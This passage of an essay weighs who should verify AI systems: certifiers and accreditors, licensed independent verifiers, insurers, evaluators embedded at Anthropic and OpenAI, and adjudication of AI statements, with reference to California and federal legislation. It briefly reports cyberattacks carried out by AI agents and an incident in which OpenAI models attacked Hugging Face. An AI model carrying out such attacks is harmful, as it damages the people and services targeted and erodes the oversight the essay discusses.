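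2. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American nonprofit, accredits Schellman. Accreditors inspect a certifier's records and watch some of its audits.
3. Accreditors from other countries review ANAB under an arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum, and ANAB takes part in reviewing them.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what accreditors should require of bodies that certify AI management systems. It came out in July 2025, after Anthropic received its first certificate. Certifiers already had to follow general rules, such as not certifying a management system they had helped to design. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology.

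Accreditors review one another, and no higher body oversees them. In the European Union, each government appoints its national accreditor, so oversight there ends with the state, but ANAB is private. Mutual review leaves room for collusion, because an accreditor that is harsh on another may expect harsh treatment in return. However, accreditors are few and well known, and a scandal at one can reduce the value of certificates from all the others.

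At each of the lower levels, the body under review pays the reviewer. Anthropic pays Schellman, and Schellman pays ANAB. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always seem less than impartial, so he thinks accreditors are needed above the auditors. But certifiers, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, generally know in advance which of their audits the accreditor will watch.

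The certificate also covers only procedures, so a company can follow every procedure in the standard and still have a model that invents a court case. Accreditors would find it hard to check more than procedures, because evaluators have not agreed on how to test AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what "good" means for its product. An accreditor can confirm that an evaluator is qualified and followed its own method, but not that the method was right.

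### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a larger role for government in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition should encourage the regulators to develop better and cheaper tests, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the results.

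Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on AI, promotes a similar scheme that uses "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. As Scholl describes it in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI developers could choose to be certified by a licensed IVO in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl adds that Hadfield and Clark's regulators could penalize a developer, while an IVO's only real sanction would be to drop the client and lose the income.

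The case for both schemes is that government officials know less about the newest AI systems than the companies do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists and change their tests without waiting for a new law.

### Where the laws stand

Under an early draft of California's Senate Bill 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

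A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to audit an AI system for compliance with California law must register first. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, have interests likely to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while a software trade association warned that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled.

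After a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom brought the deadlines forward and asked four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stricter rules. The resulting report, published in November, recommends compulsory independent oversight of major developers. IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

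In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. An earlier draft called for audits twice a year and for a federal centre for AI standards to certify the IVOs, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

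| Measure | Who approves the verifiers | What a verified company gains | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | A state agency | Evidence it can use in court | Law; criteria for IVOs due by May 2027 |
| California, November report | The state | Compliance with a legal duty | Recommendations; legislature returns on 7 December |
| Connecticut, pilot scheme | The consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | Some help in court, but not full protection | Law since spring 2026 |
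| Virginia, HB 797 | Not decided | Not decided | Law ordering a study, due on 1 November |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | The federal government | Compliance with a legal duty | Bill in the House of Representatives |

California's recommendations have a good chance of becoming law in some form. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host who wants even stricter rules, reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them. Wiblin also thinks Congress is unlikely to override state AI laws this session, though companies could still challenge the new rules in court.

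### The case against hired referees

In most of these schemes, the AI developer chooses and pays the verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw. Like the plants in Gujarat, a developer has reason to prefer a lenient verifier, so a strict one may lose business. A licence sets a minimum standard, but competition for clients pushes every verifier towards it.

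SB 813 addresses part of the problem. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result of the assessment. The developer can still make future contracts depend on the result. If an IVO earns $2 million for each yearly audit, a developer that expects to need ten more can offer it $20 million of future work without breaking the rule.

Scholl's main example of how licensing can fail is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, just as IVOs would. Being strict would have lost them market share immediately, while any punishment for being lenient was years away and never threatened their survival. Scholl also notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting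 firms because so few would remain. Connecticut, with at most five IVOs, could face the same problem.

Withdrawing a licence is an especially weak threat when the harm is rare. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient verifier approves five such models. There is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them causes a disaster within ten years, in which case the verifier's record would look perfect. Government inspectors could find the bad work sooner by repeating some of the tests, but they would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to leave to private firms.

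### Insurers as judges of risk

AI Frontiers proposes instead requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also pays for misjudging it. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A verifier that would lose a licence worth $50 million has an expected loss of $500,000 a year, which a $2 million fee easily covers. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have an expected loss of $10 million a year. It would have to charge at least that much, refuse coverage or get the developer to make the model safer. If better safeguards cut the risk to 0.1%, the insurer's expected loss would fall by $9 million a year, and it could share the saving with the developer through a lower premium.

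Insurers may also care about harm that a developer would ignore. A blog post by LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits when fires don't spread. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers would gain from safety research that helped all of them.

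But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay for. If a disaster caused $100 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer could ignore the other $99 billion. Insurers also have to know the risk before they can price it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. The CSIS paper is about businesses that use AI, however, and a law could give the insurers of a few large developers better access.

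Insurers would probably still hire verifiers to examine the models. They would have more reason than developers to choose strict ones, because they could have to pay large claims if a verifier missed a danger. The arrangement would depend on courts to decide who is liable and on insurance regulators to ensure that insurers can pay.

### How supporters reply

In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) argues that competition need not reward leniency if the government judges verifiers by results. It says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to the same public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". It also says the government should be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. That partly answers the objection about rare disasters,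 since officials wouldn't have to wait for one, but they would still depend on verifiers to report the weaknesses.

Supporters also compare IVOs with what exists now. In a Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom writes that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework" and likens independent verification to a crash test. Even a verifier with a conflict of interest may find problems that a developer missed or would have kept quiet about. But its certificate could do harm if it made the public or a court less suspicious of a dangerous product.

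Another proposal is to keep the verifiers but change who hires them. The November report recommends that California consider having state officials assign auditors to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, as Jefferson Public Radio reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Together, these changes would make AI audits more like the system that worked in Gujarat, but would remove much of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark were counting on to improve the tests.

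Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California law on auditors, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing just for show. Under a voluntary scheme, the developers with most to hide can stay out or look for the easiest certificate.

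### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some evaluators already work inside the leading AI companies without a licence. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

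In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A request is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

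In September, over 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking AI companies to give evaluators full editorial control and the same access as internal safety staff, and to admit several groups on equal terms. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close on access and editorial control, but the other evaluators there don't get equal terms. OpenAI admits four groups but limits what each may examine.

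Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners answer to a regulator and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and have no legal duty to keep them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted to be let back in.

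An evaluator can also depend on a company for the resources it needs. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could have paid for the work themselves, and a related model might overlook the same things as the one in the attack, though this doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

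Under the November recommendations, a company could still redact the public version of the findings, but state officials would see the full version. The public would have to trust those officials to notice if the company had redacted more than trade secrets.

These evaluators assess models and companies, not individual outputs. They may report that a model rarely deceives its users or that its maker takes security seriously, but a tenant couldn't use either finding to determine whether a letter the model wrote to their landlord states the law correctly.

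### Courts for AI statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests two kinds of institution. Adjudication bodies would decide whether a challenged AI statement was true, while certification bodies would assess whether an AI system was reliably truthful. Governments could set these up by law, or the industry could do so itself.

The adjudicators would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose an AI system tells a tenant that a landlord has 14 days to return a deposit, when the law allows 21. The adjudicators would not have to show that the tenant lost money, which can be hard to trace, or find out what the system "believed". Evans and colleagues avoid a test of belief partly because it could reward developers whose systems sincerely believed convenient falsehoods.

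The standard could rise as AI improves, so a mistake that is excusable one year might be negligent a few years later. It might also excuse mistakes that all systems share. If every leading model had learned the same wrong deadline from the same outdated websites, the adjudicators could find the statement false but not negligent, even though the tenant would still have the wrong date.

Evans and colleagues worry most that a government or party could capture the adjudicators and use them for censorship or propaganda by declaring inconvenient statements false. Even honest adjudicators could do harm by entrenching today's opinions, because AI systems might stop offering ideas that the official view rejected. A bad ruling would be worse than a corrupt rating for one checker, because it could change what every AI system tells its users.

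To limit these dangers, the proposed rules would target egregious falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. AI systems could suggest alternative theories as long as they were truthful about them, and adjudicators would not be tied closely to past rulings. These safeguards would help more against an overconfident adjudicator than against a captured one, which could call an opponent's claim egregious.

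### Many intermediaries instead of one authority

Richard Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, argues against giving this job to any central authority, whether made up of experts or AI systems. He describes a circular problem in which an AI system's designers must know that its method is reliable to know that it has correctly labelled a claim as misinformation, but must know that the claims it labels are misinformation to know that the method is reliable.

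He thinks expert consensus doesn't easily resolve this circularity. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts, and a majority can be wrong. Some scientific facts, such as the double helix structure of DNA, are so secure that nobody expects them to change, but they settle few political disputes. Somebody would still have to choose which consensus the system should follow on everything else.

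Williams would rely instead on many human intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and civil society groups, who explain expert findings to the public and challenge one another's mistakes. AI would be one more source among them. He distinguishes experts' trust in one another's research from ordinary people's trust in experts. Experts can base their trust on data and methods, but people who can't assess these need someone who understands their concerns and can explain why a finding deserves belief.

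This arrangement is harder to capture, because a government would have to corrupt many rivals instead of one office. But Williams offers no measurements showing that competing intermediaries are more accurate. He finds it plausible that specialisation makes them good on the whole, but he also cites the philosopher Daniel Williams's argument that people can win attention and status by supplying attractive excuses for false beliefs. An audience that chooses its own intermediaries may reward those that flatter it, much as a developer rewards a lenient auditor.

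His approach also suits public questions better than private ones. Thousands of people have a reason to challenge an AI system's false claim about vaccines, but if the system puts the wrong deadline in a tenant's letter, probably only the landlord will read it closely, and the landlord may prefer to say nothing.
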